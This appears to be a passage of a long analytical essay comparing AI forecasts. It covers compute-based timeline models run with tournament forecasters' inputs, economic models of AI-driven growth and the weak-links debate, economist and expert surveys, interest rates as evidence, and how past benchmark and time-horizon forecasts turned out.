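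Cotra's figure for operations per dollar was closer than the crowd's in the 2023 check, but the crowd's is closer for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 10¹⁸ per dollar. That total is about 16 times what the crowd's inputs imply for 2025 and about an eighth of what Cotra's imply. Cotra was therefore nearer on total operations, but by much less than the spending forecasts alone suggest.

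The growth rates matter more for distant dates, and both sides' rates were too low. The crowd's three rates together imply that effective compute roughly doubles each year, and Cotra's imply that it grows by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5. Astral Codex Ten reports growth by a factor of 10.7. Cotra's model would therefore no longer give 2090, because that date depends on spending forecasts that are already out of date.

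### The gap that the inputs don't explain

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median forecasts for 2070 were 3.75% for TAI and 13% for AGI. Their views on prices, spending and algorithms can't explain this second gap, because the model already uses them.

However, these numbers refer to different events. The model gives the chance that somebody can afford the computation, whether or not anyone builds the AI. In the survey, TAI required world output in one year to exceed the highest output of any earlier year by more than 15%. AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, "in economic terms or otherwise". The AGI definition is arguably closer to what Cotra had in mind, an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, so comparing 35%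 with 3.75% exaggerates the disagreement about her model.

Odds make the steps easier to compare. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 50% chance has odds of 1.

| By 2070 | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| TAI is affordable, with Cotra's inputs | About 60% | 1.5 |
| TAI is affordable, with superforecasters' inputs | About 35% | 0.54 |
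| AGI exists, superforecasters' direct forecast | 13% | 0.15 |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year, superforecasters' direct forecast | 3.75% | 0.04 |

(The 60% is an interpolation between the model's results for 2050 and 2100.)

Each step divides the odds by roughly three or four. Inputs therefore account for a little under half of the gap between Cotra's model and the superforecasters on AGI, and less than a third of the gap on TAI. The last step, from AGI to rapid growth, is a disagreement about economics, which Cotra's model of computation can't resolve.

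### The same exercise with Epoch's model

Hadshar repeated the exercise with the Direct Approach, a model that Epoch released in May 2023. It resembles biological anchors but estimates the computation needed from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between an AI's training computation and its performance. The tournament's question about chip prices didn't fit this model, so Hadshar replaced only the inputs for spending and algorithms.

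| Inputs to the Direct Approach | Yearly growth in spending | Median date for TAI | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2070 | Direct forecast of TAI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's | 34% to 91% | 2036 | 70% | 76% | Not asked |
| Superforecasters' | 6% to 11% | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 3.75% |
| Experts' | 6% to 20% | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 16% |

Spending growth again made the most difference, closely followed by algorithms. This time the crowd was more pessimistic about algorithms, because Epoch had newer research showing faster progress. Epoch's defaults extrapolate past trends and don't represent its staff's overall views.

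Replacing Epoch's inputs with the superforecasters' in the Direct Approach divides the odds for 2070 by 2.8, about the same as in Cotra's model. But the remaining gap is larger, because the Direct Approach still gives 53%, compared with 35% from Cotra's model. Some of that 18-point difference may arise because the Direct Approach kept Epoch's figures for chip prices. The rest comes from differences between the models, including how each estimates the computation needed. The size of the unexplained gap therefore depends on which model we use. It is smaller for the experts, whose direct forecast was 16%.

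### Who is right about the rest?

The superforecasters' direct answers for 2070 were 13% for AGI and 3.75% for 15% growth. With their inputs, Cotra's model reaches those probabilities in about 2042 and 2031, respectively. Somebody who accepted both the model's results and the direct answers would have to expect a delay of about 28 years between the computation becoming affordable and AGI, and about 39 years for 15% growth.

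Some delay is plausible. In Cotra's model, affordable computation is enough, but a developer also needs suitable training data and a method that works. Governments might restrict development, and a war could interrupt it. The direct forecasts are unconditional, so they include all of these possibilities. The tournament's comments also suggest that many participants wouldn't have accepted the model's assumptions. Still, 28 years is a long time for obstacles to hold up something so valuable. Some of the obstacles that the teams listed, such as scarce data and a war over Taiwan, had already lowered their spending forecasts and raised their price forecasts, so the full effect of those obstacles can't be counted again to explain the delay.

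Base rates could explain more of the disagreement. The superforecasters' 13% by 2070 falls between Davidson's outside-view figures of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Someone who relied on the outside view alone could therefore reach a similar forecast, though Davidson meant his figures only as a starting point.

The survey answers also contradict one another. The superforecasters' median probability of growth above 15% was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The experts' medians were 16% and 10%. If the same people answered both questions consistently, the median for the longer period couldn't be lower. Two extra years also can't explain why about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, while about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%.

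These contradictions suggest that people hadn't thought carefully about the long-run questions, and that different wording could have changed their answers considerably. That might explain much of the gap between 35% and 13%. It is unlikely to explain the gap between 35% and 3.75%, since the superforecasters at least consistently thought 15% growth was very unlikely.

Forecasters also seem to have neglected compounding. The highest spending growth in the superforecasters' range was only 11% a year. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters on chip prices had used faulty data, and some predicted future prices worse than those already available. These are mistakes about inputs, but people who forecast costs by adding a modest multiplier to today's may well forecast AI capabilities the same way. The tournament's superforecasters also underestimated AI on the benchmark questions that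 have resolved so far.

The inputs also depend partly on the conclusion. Cotra's spending path assumes that companies see a chance to build TAI, which would give them an enormous reason to invest. Someone who doubts that TAI is coming should therefore forecast lower spending, so an apparent disagreement about spending may partly be a disagreement about AI. A modeller's choice of inputs may also depend on the date they expect. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted other parameters to keep a reasonable-sounding date.

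### The input that nobody asked about

Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Hadshar's work, objected that the tournament had left out the most important input, which is how much computation TAI would need. He said that changing only Cotra's estimate of that requirement to one he found reasonable would bring the model's median forward to about 2030, and that a more extreme estimate in the other direction could push it back arbitrarily far. He therefore considered the exercise good practice for the real question.

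Hadshar accepts that the model is very sensitive to the requirement, and that a low enough requirement allows TAI very soon even with the crowd's inputs. But with Cotra's estimate of the requirement, the other inputs still move the date by 40 years. Another commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's own date would also move later if spending barely grew.

The objection also makes it harder to interpret the gap that remains. The superforecasters may have rejected the model's logic, or they may have disagreed about an input, thinking that TAI needs far more computation than Cotra estimated. At the growth rates they gave for prices and spending, a 28-year delay corresponds to a requirement about a thousand times higher. If algorithms also kept improving at the crowd's rate, it would be about 200 million times higher. A thousandfold difference isn't outlandish, since Cotra's own median estimates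 for short and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million.

In a later study of AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more direct way to locate such disagreements. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. A tournament could test the compute requirement similarly by asking for the chance of AGI within five years of a training run of a stated size. A superforecaster who gave a low answer for 10³¹ operations and a high one for 10³⁸ would disagree with Cotra about how much compute AGI requires, while one who gave low answers for both would reject the idea that enough compute leads to AGI.

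## Why do growth models and economists differ over what capable AI would do to output?

People who expect very capable AI don't always expect very fast growth. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters, for example, thought AGI by 2070 more than three times as likely as growth above 15% in a year. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). When a timeline question defines transformative AI by economic growth, a crowd that doubts AI will raise growth that much will give a late date, even if it expects very capable AI soon.

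### Why growth could accelerate

An economy can use its output to buy more machines, but not more people. If AI could do everything that workers do, buying chips and electricity would add workers too. Those AI workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them, and some would do research that makes the others more productive.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, express this with a short equation:

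Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is productivity, K is everything that money can buy for production, and β measures how strongly output responds to K. Research raises A, but ideas get harder to find. The estimate used for the United States implies that doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. If K doubles too, output is multiplied by 2^(β + 0.32). Growth accelerates when β + 0.32 is above 1, because output then more than doubles each time research effort and K double.

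Without AI, K is only capital and β is about 0.3. Doubling capital and research then raises output by only 54%, so growth fades unless the population grows. If AI can replace labour, β could be close to 1, and the same doubling multiplies output by 2.5. Output more than doubles whenever β is above 0.68, which is enough to keep growth from fading even if the population doesn't grow.

The equation doesn't make growth fast straight away. With β at 1, the growth rate only doubles by the time output is ten times as large. Erdil and Besiroglu's case for speed rests more on how cheaply an economy could add digital workers. Even with no new ideas at all, they calculate, growth would exceed 30% a year if:

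Cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest. If an AI worker needs as much computation as a common estimate for the human brain, it would have cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and a savings rate of 20% would meet the condition. If it needs ten times as much computation, people would have to save everything they produce. Computation gets cheaper every year, so the later such AI arrives, the easier the condition is to meet.

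Economists in this debate call growth above 30% in a year explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are "about even". Since that covers both steps, their odds of explosive growth given widespread automation must be better than even. They think regulation, slow automation or shortages of land and energy are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. For example, people have built on only about 1.5% of the habitable land, so output could grow nearly a hundredfold without using land more efficiently. That would take about 17 years at 30% growth.

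### How a few hard tasks can hold it back

Suppose that making a product takes ten stages of one hour each, with one worker at each stage, and that AI learns to do nine of them instantly. Each product now takes one hour of work instead of ten. If the workers from the other nine stages can all help with the last one, output rises tenfold. If they can't, output stays where it is, because the last stage is a bottleneck. In both cases, making AI better at the nine stages it already does can't raise output any further.

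Economists describe how severe such bottlenecks are with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks still gives limited output overall. The ten-stage example has a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. They give a formula for what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy:

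New output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

This assumes that nobody moves to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu have a similar formula but assume that all the freed resources move there, which changes the exponent to 1 / (1 − σ). The table applies both formulas.

| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everything moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everything moves |
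|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.03 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti emphasise the first column, where infinitely productive AI in every cognitive job raises output by less than a fifth. Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise the hundredfold gain from automating 90% of tasks when σ is 0.5. Much of the apparent conflict is about whether a displaced accountant can do something useful in a hospital or on a building site. Real economies fall somewhere between no such movement and free movement, and probably get closer to free movement over time as people retrain and investors build different things.

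The rest of the difference depends on σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States, and say σ would have to be below about 0.33 to block a massive increase in output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, but for substitution between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms automate more tasks, so capital can replace labour fairly easily even if tasks can't replace one another. The published estimates therefore probably overstate σ for tasks, which favours Jones and Tonetti.

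Both formulas imply that most of the gain from automation comes when the last tasks are automated. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". An economy could therefore automate much of its work and still grow at an ordinary rate.

### What the models say

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity is Acemoglu's, which Cunningham (2025) summarises in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect 20% of American tasks and that 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. Automating a task would save 27% of its labour cost, or about 15% of its total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel put other published estimates into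 the same kind of calculation and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much.

Epoch's *GATE* (2025) is at the other extreme. In the model, investment buys effective compute, which determines what share of tasks AI can do. Automation then raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. A single planner makes all investment decisions to maximize people's consumption over time. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that exceeding 30% requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

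GATE's default σ is about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. Potlogea and Ho also tried a version in which displaced workers never find other tasks, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. Growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive near full automation.

Few people at Epoch take GATE's default numbers literally. Those numbers include growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model's planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project, and Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so large. One reason may be that GATE treats software as a perfect substitute for labour in every task, even though Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says much of the work would need robots.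 Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations fall between Acemoglu's estimate and GATE's. They estimate that machines have improved at the tasks they do at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If AI continues that pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It then explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need them, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

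These results depend on how accurately the history of automation was measured. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines across private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Two critics of the paper object to different parts of it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that the two camps differ mainly because economists treat weak links as a serious constraint. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. So even among people who expect faster growth, it isn't clear whether economists are wrong about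 the economy or about AI.

### What economists and other forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate those two questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours and used nearly the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 as LEAP. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability.

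Everyone forecast American economic growth, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn. The table gives the median forecasts of average yearly growth and groups the company employees and policy researchers together as AI experts.

| Group | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
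| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so every group was forecasting little change from AI by 2030. The economists didn't expect AI itself to stall, since on average they gave moderate progress a 47% chance and rapid progress 14%. Their 2.5% growth forecast is therefore not evidence that capable AI is far away.

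The economists' most common explanation was that technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did, taking decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. They were also much less certain about the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for the late 2040s gave a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1% and a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%.

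LEAP's experts gave somewhat higher forecasts in summer 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about all advanced economies. The median expert expected growth of 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is defensible under their own field's models if bottlenecks are severe and people can't easily change jobs. According to Karger and colleagues, it would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than the economists' all-things-considered forecast. In the weak-links formula, with σ at 0.3 and nobody changing jobs, a country would gain about that much by fully automating 40% of its economy. But the forecast is harder to defend because the scenario has robots that can help in any home or factory by 2030, and companies then have twenty years to adopt them. Even Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation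 has growth near 10% by 2040. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical growth figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues used the conditional forecasts to measure where economists disagree. They combined the economists' probability distributions for growth and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, among four sources.

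| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

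Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Of the part that comes from disagreement between forecasters, about 98% is over what AI would do to the economy and only 2% is over how fast AI will progress.

An example shows why the second share is so low. The economists' median forecast for growth in 2025–2029 was 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Suppose two economists accept both numbers, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other gives it 35%, with the rest going to moderate progress. Their overall forecasts differ by 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.2 percentage points. The middle half of the economists' forecasts for rapid progress ranged much more widely, from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

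But if both economists thought that rapid progress meant 30% growth, their forecasts would differ by 8 points. So how much the pace of AI matters depends on how much people think AI would raise growth, and nearly everyone in this sample expected a fairly small effect. The calculation also caps growth at 10%, so a few extreme forecasts don't dominate it. It is good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but weak evidence about why they disagree with the people who built GATE.

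The scenarios also leave room for other explanations. They describe AI only in 2030, so two economists who expect very different AI in 2045 would seem to disagree about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people could also interpret "rapid" differently. They think the effect was small, because the written explanations mostly described similar AI, with faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

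Cunningham compared published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". Acemoglu's estimate partly supports him. If AI automated every task instead of 4.6% of them, with the same savings on each, the gain would be 15% over ten years, or about 1.4 percentage points a year. Changing only the share of tasks therefore raises the estimate twentyfold, although Acemoglu's formula is meant for small changes and is unreliable for one this large.

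That still leaves a gap of about twentyfold between 1.4 points and 30. Part of it comes from assumptions about AI, since a system that fully replaced workers would presumably save more than 27% of their cost. The rest comes from economic assumptions, because in Acemoglu's calculation higher output doesn't lead to more AI workers or more ideas. Cunningham is right that the lowest published forecasts assume weak AI. But when Karger and colleagues told economists to assume strong AI, their forecasts hardly moved towards the highest ones. So adopting the AI Futures Project's views about AI would not, on its own, lead the economists to forecast explosive growth.

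### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors are another crowd, with much more money at stake than panel forecasters. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that investors' expectations about AI should appear in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill everyone, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings. Since real interest rates on 30- to 50-year borrowing were low, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong.

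The effect depends on how confident investors are. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to somebody who will by then be a thousand times richer, and nothing at all to somebody who is dead. In a standard model, a 10% chance of either outcome therefore lowers the bond's price by at most 10%, however fast growth would be. With p for that chance and T for the number of years, the most it can add to the interest rate is:

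−ln(1 − p) / T

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years | Most it can add to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| 3.75% | 0.13 points a year |
| 10% | 0.35 points a year |
| 50% | 2.3 points a year |
| 90% | 7.7 points a year |

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors as a whole aren't confident of explosive growth. But investors could still see a one-in-ten chance of it, because government borrowing or a change in savings habits could easily hide the third of a point this would add to rates.

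Interest rates are also poor evidence about when AGI will arrive. Chow and colleagues' two explanations leave out a third, favoured by the economists in Karger and colleagues' study, that AI could become very capable soon but raise growth by only about a percentage point. Interest rates would then barely move, even if markets had priced AI correctly.

Other objections concern how much people would save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that economic growth is not "really one thing". If AI brings treatments and other goods that nobody can buy today, people might save more to afford them. People who fear extinction might also keep saving, since money would still be useful if they turned out to be wrong.

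Maresca (2025) considers another reason to save: households may race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives. In his model, they accept lower returns from productive capital because wealth becomes strategically valuable, but beliefs about AI still push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. If he is right, saving for an AI future doesn't explain why rates were low.

Chow and colleagues first made their argument in 2023 or earlier, before many of the forecasts in the previous sections shifted to earlier dates, so the low interest rates they cited can't show what investors believe in 2026. A rise since then wouldn't be clear evidence that investors had changed their minds about AI, because public debt and the cost of building data centres can also raise rates.

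### What each side would have to be wrong about

Growth would reach 30% after rapid progress only if the economists were wrong about both adoption and bottlenecks. Companies would have to adopt AI in years instead of decades. AI and robots would also have to take over nearly every essential task, or workers and capital would have to move quickly to the tasks that remained. Slow adoption alone could prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years, or about 12% growth a year.

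Growth can stay near 3.5% only if GATE is wrong about at least one of three things: how easily tasks replace one another, how much work software can do without robots, or how much people will invest. GATE was clearly wrong about investment in 2025. Its version with cautious investors lowers the planner's initial spending from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending.

Growth statistics may take a long time to settle the question. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates 3% of tasks grow at almost the same rate for 75 years. Their faster simulation is easier to test. If AI fits the rapid description by 2030 and American growth is still between 3% and 4% in 2040, the economists will have been right about bottlenecks or adoption. Growth above 10% by then would mean they were wrong about both.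 If AI falls well short of the rapid description, we won't be able to tell from slow growth which side was right about the economics.

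## Which has been closer to what happened?

The growth statistics needed to settle the argument about the economy may not be available until the 2040s, but many shorter-range forecasts of AI itself have already resolved. Since 2020, crowds and models have both mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The main exceptions are forecasts for 2025 by people who already expected very fast progress, some of whom overestimated benchmark scores.

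### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters and experts whose forecasts Hadshar put into Cotra's model also forecast the best scores AI would reach on three benchmarks, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects), and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). In addition, they forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

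AI did better on all four than most of the forecasters expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
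| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even a good forecaster will sometimes give 10% to something that happens. But if the superforecasters' ranges had been about right, AI progress would have landed in the fastest fifth of them only a fifth of the time. It landed there on all four questions. That would happen by chance about once in 600 tries if the questions were unrelated, but better language models raised all the scores together, so the result is closer to one large surprise than to four.

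Both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so the forecasters weren't simply pessimistic about new technology. The experts made smaller errors on AI, but the two groups performed about equally well across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

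The Institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which was perhaps enough to beat the first rule but not the second. However, this comparison covers all 38 questions, and the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. On the four AI questions, predicting no change would have been less accurate than any of the superforecasters' forecasts.

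### A crowd that expected fast progress

A later crowd was much better at forecasting benchmark results. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or X posts. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

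| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
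| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Anyone who answered after the announcement had an easier task. Even with those higher scores as the baseline, the median forecast was closer to the outcome on all five benchmarks than an assumption of no further progress.

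Of all the benchmarks, the forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, partly because many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of more scrutiny. These respondents did better than the tournament's forecasters, but that doesn't prove they were more skilled, because they were forecasting only one year ahead instead of two or three.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey had given people an outdated starting figure for the three companies' combined revenue, which was actually about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only about $3 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

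Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion, and overestimated nearly every benchmark. Even a crowd that assumed fast progress underestimated revenue, which depends on customers finding AI useful.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

On 8 May 2026, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. That was already close to LEAP's spring forecasts for the end of the year, in which the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5.

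We can check what a plain trend would have given on 20 April, when the survey opened and the record was 1.5 hours. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He was using the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. With 255 days left in the year, the forecast is:

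Horizon at the end of 2026 = 1.5 hours × 2^(255 / doubling time in days)

| Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 210 days | 3.5 hours |
| 185 days | 3.9 hours |
| 135 days | 5.6 hours |

The panel's answers almost match the long-run trend. Some panellists may have extrapolated it, which would mean they ignored the previous year's faster growth. Extrapolating that faster growth would also have been too slow, because it doesn't reach 3.1 hours until September.

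The year isn't over, but the record time horizon can't fall. If it grows from its 8 May level of 3.1 hours, doubling every 210 or 135 days, it would reach 6.8 or 10.5 hours by the end of December, two to three times the panel's forecast. At those rates, it would reach eight hours between November 2026 and February 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median superforecaster expected this in 2028 and the median expert in 2030. For either date to be right, growth would have to slow well below its long-run rate.

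By the summer, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

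In LEAP's best-known forecast about mathematics, made in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and a quarter put it below 30%. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day.

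The formal outcome has to wait for the Clay Mathematics Institute. If it is "yes", the median forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, while the experts at 81% and 30% get 0.04 and 0.49. The median's score would be respectable, but a 60% chance by 2040 hardly suggests a proof in 2026. If a panellist thought the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies only about 8% by November 2026, and less if the panellist expected the chance to rise as AI improved. The crowd was right that the event was more likely than not, but was probably surprised by how soon it came.

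### How plain trends have done

A trend also needs a track record before anyone relies on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the time horizon, put o3's 50% horizon at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR posted o3's result on 16 April 2025. The table extends the trend from that result, at the long-run rate and at the faster rate Greenblatt estimated for 2025, and compares both projections with three later models.

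| Model | Result posted | Trend, 210-day doubling | Trend, 135-day doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.7 hours | 3.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.1 hours | 6.5 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5.1 hours | 9.0 hours | About 12 hours |

The long-run rate was closer for the first two models, and the faster rate was closer for the third. In April 2025 nobody could have known which rate would fit better, although METR had already noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. Even a plain extrapolation requires someone to judge which years to use. GPT-5's result also disappointed some people who expected a jump. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by the time GPT-5 came out.

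The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long each task takes people. Such errors could change the horizons by more than a factor of two in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So it is safer to score forecasts of how fast the horizon grows than forecasts of how long it is.

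Cotra was right to forecast faster growth than the trend, but her adjustment was much too small. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was just under five hours, the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She forecast 24 because growth seemed to have sped up. By February, Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours, solving 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) said she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

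The same thing happened with Epoch's Capabilities Index. The record was 154 in January and had been rising 15.5 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 169 or 170 by the end of 2026, and Cotra forecast 169. By 11 November, the record was 174, according to that day's issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. With seven weeks of the year left, it was already 5 points above her forecast, or about four months of growth at the earlier rate.

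This probably means another LEAP forecast was also too low. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Cotra estimated that an index of 169 corresponds to about 85% on that benchmark, though she thought the true score might be nearer 80%. If she is right, AI passed the experts' 2030 forecast about four years early.

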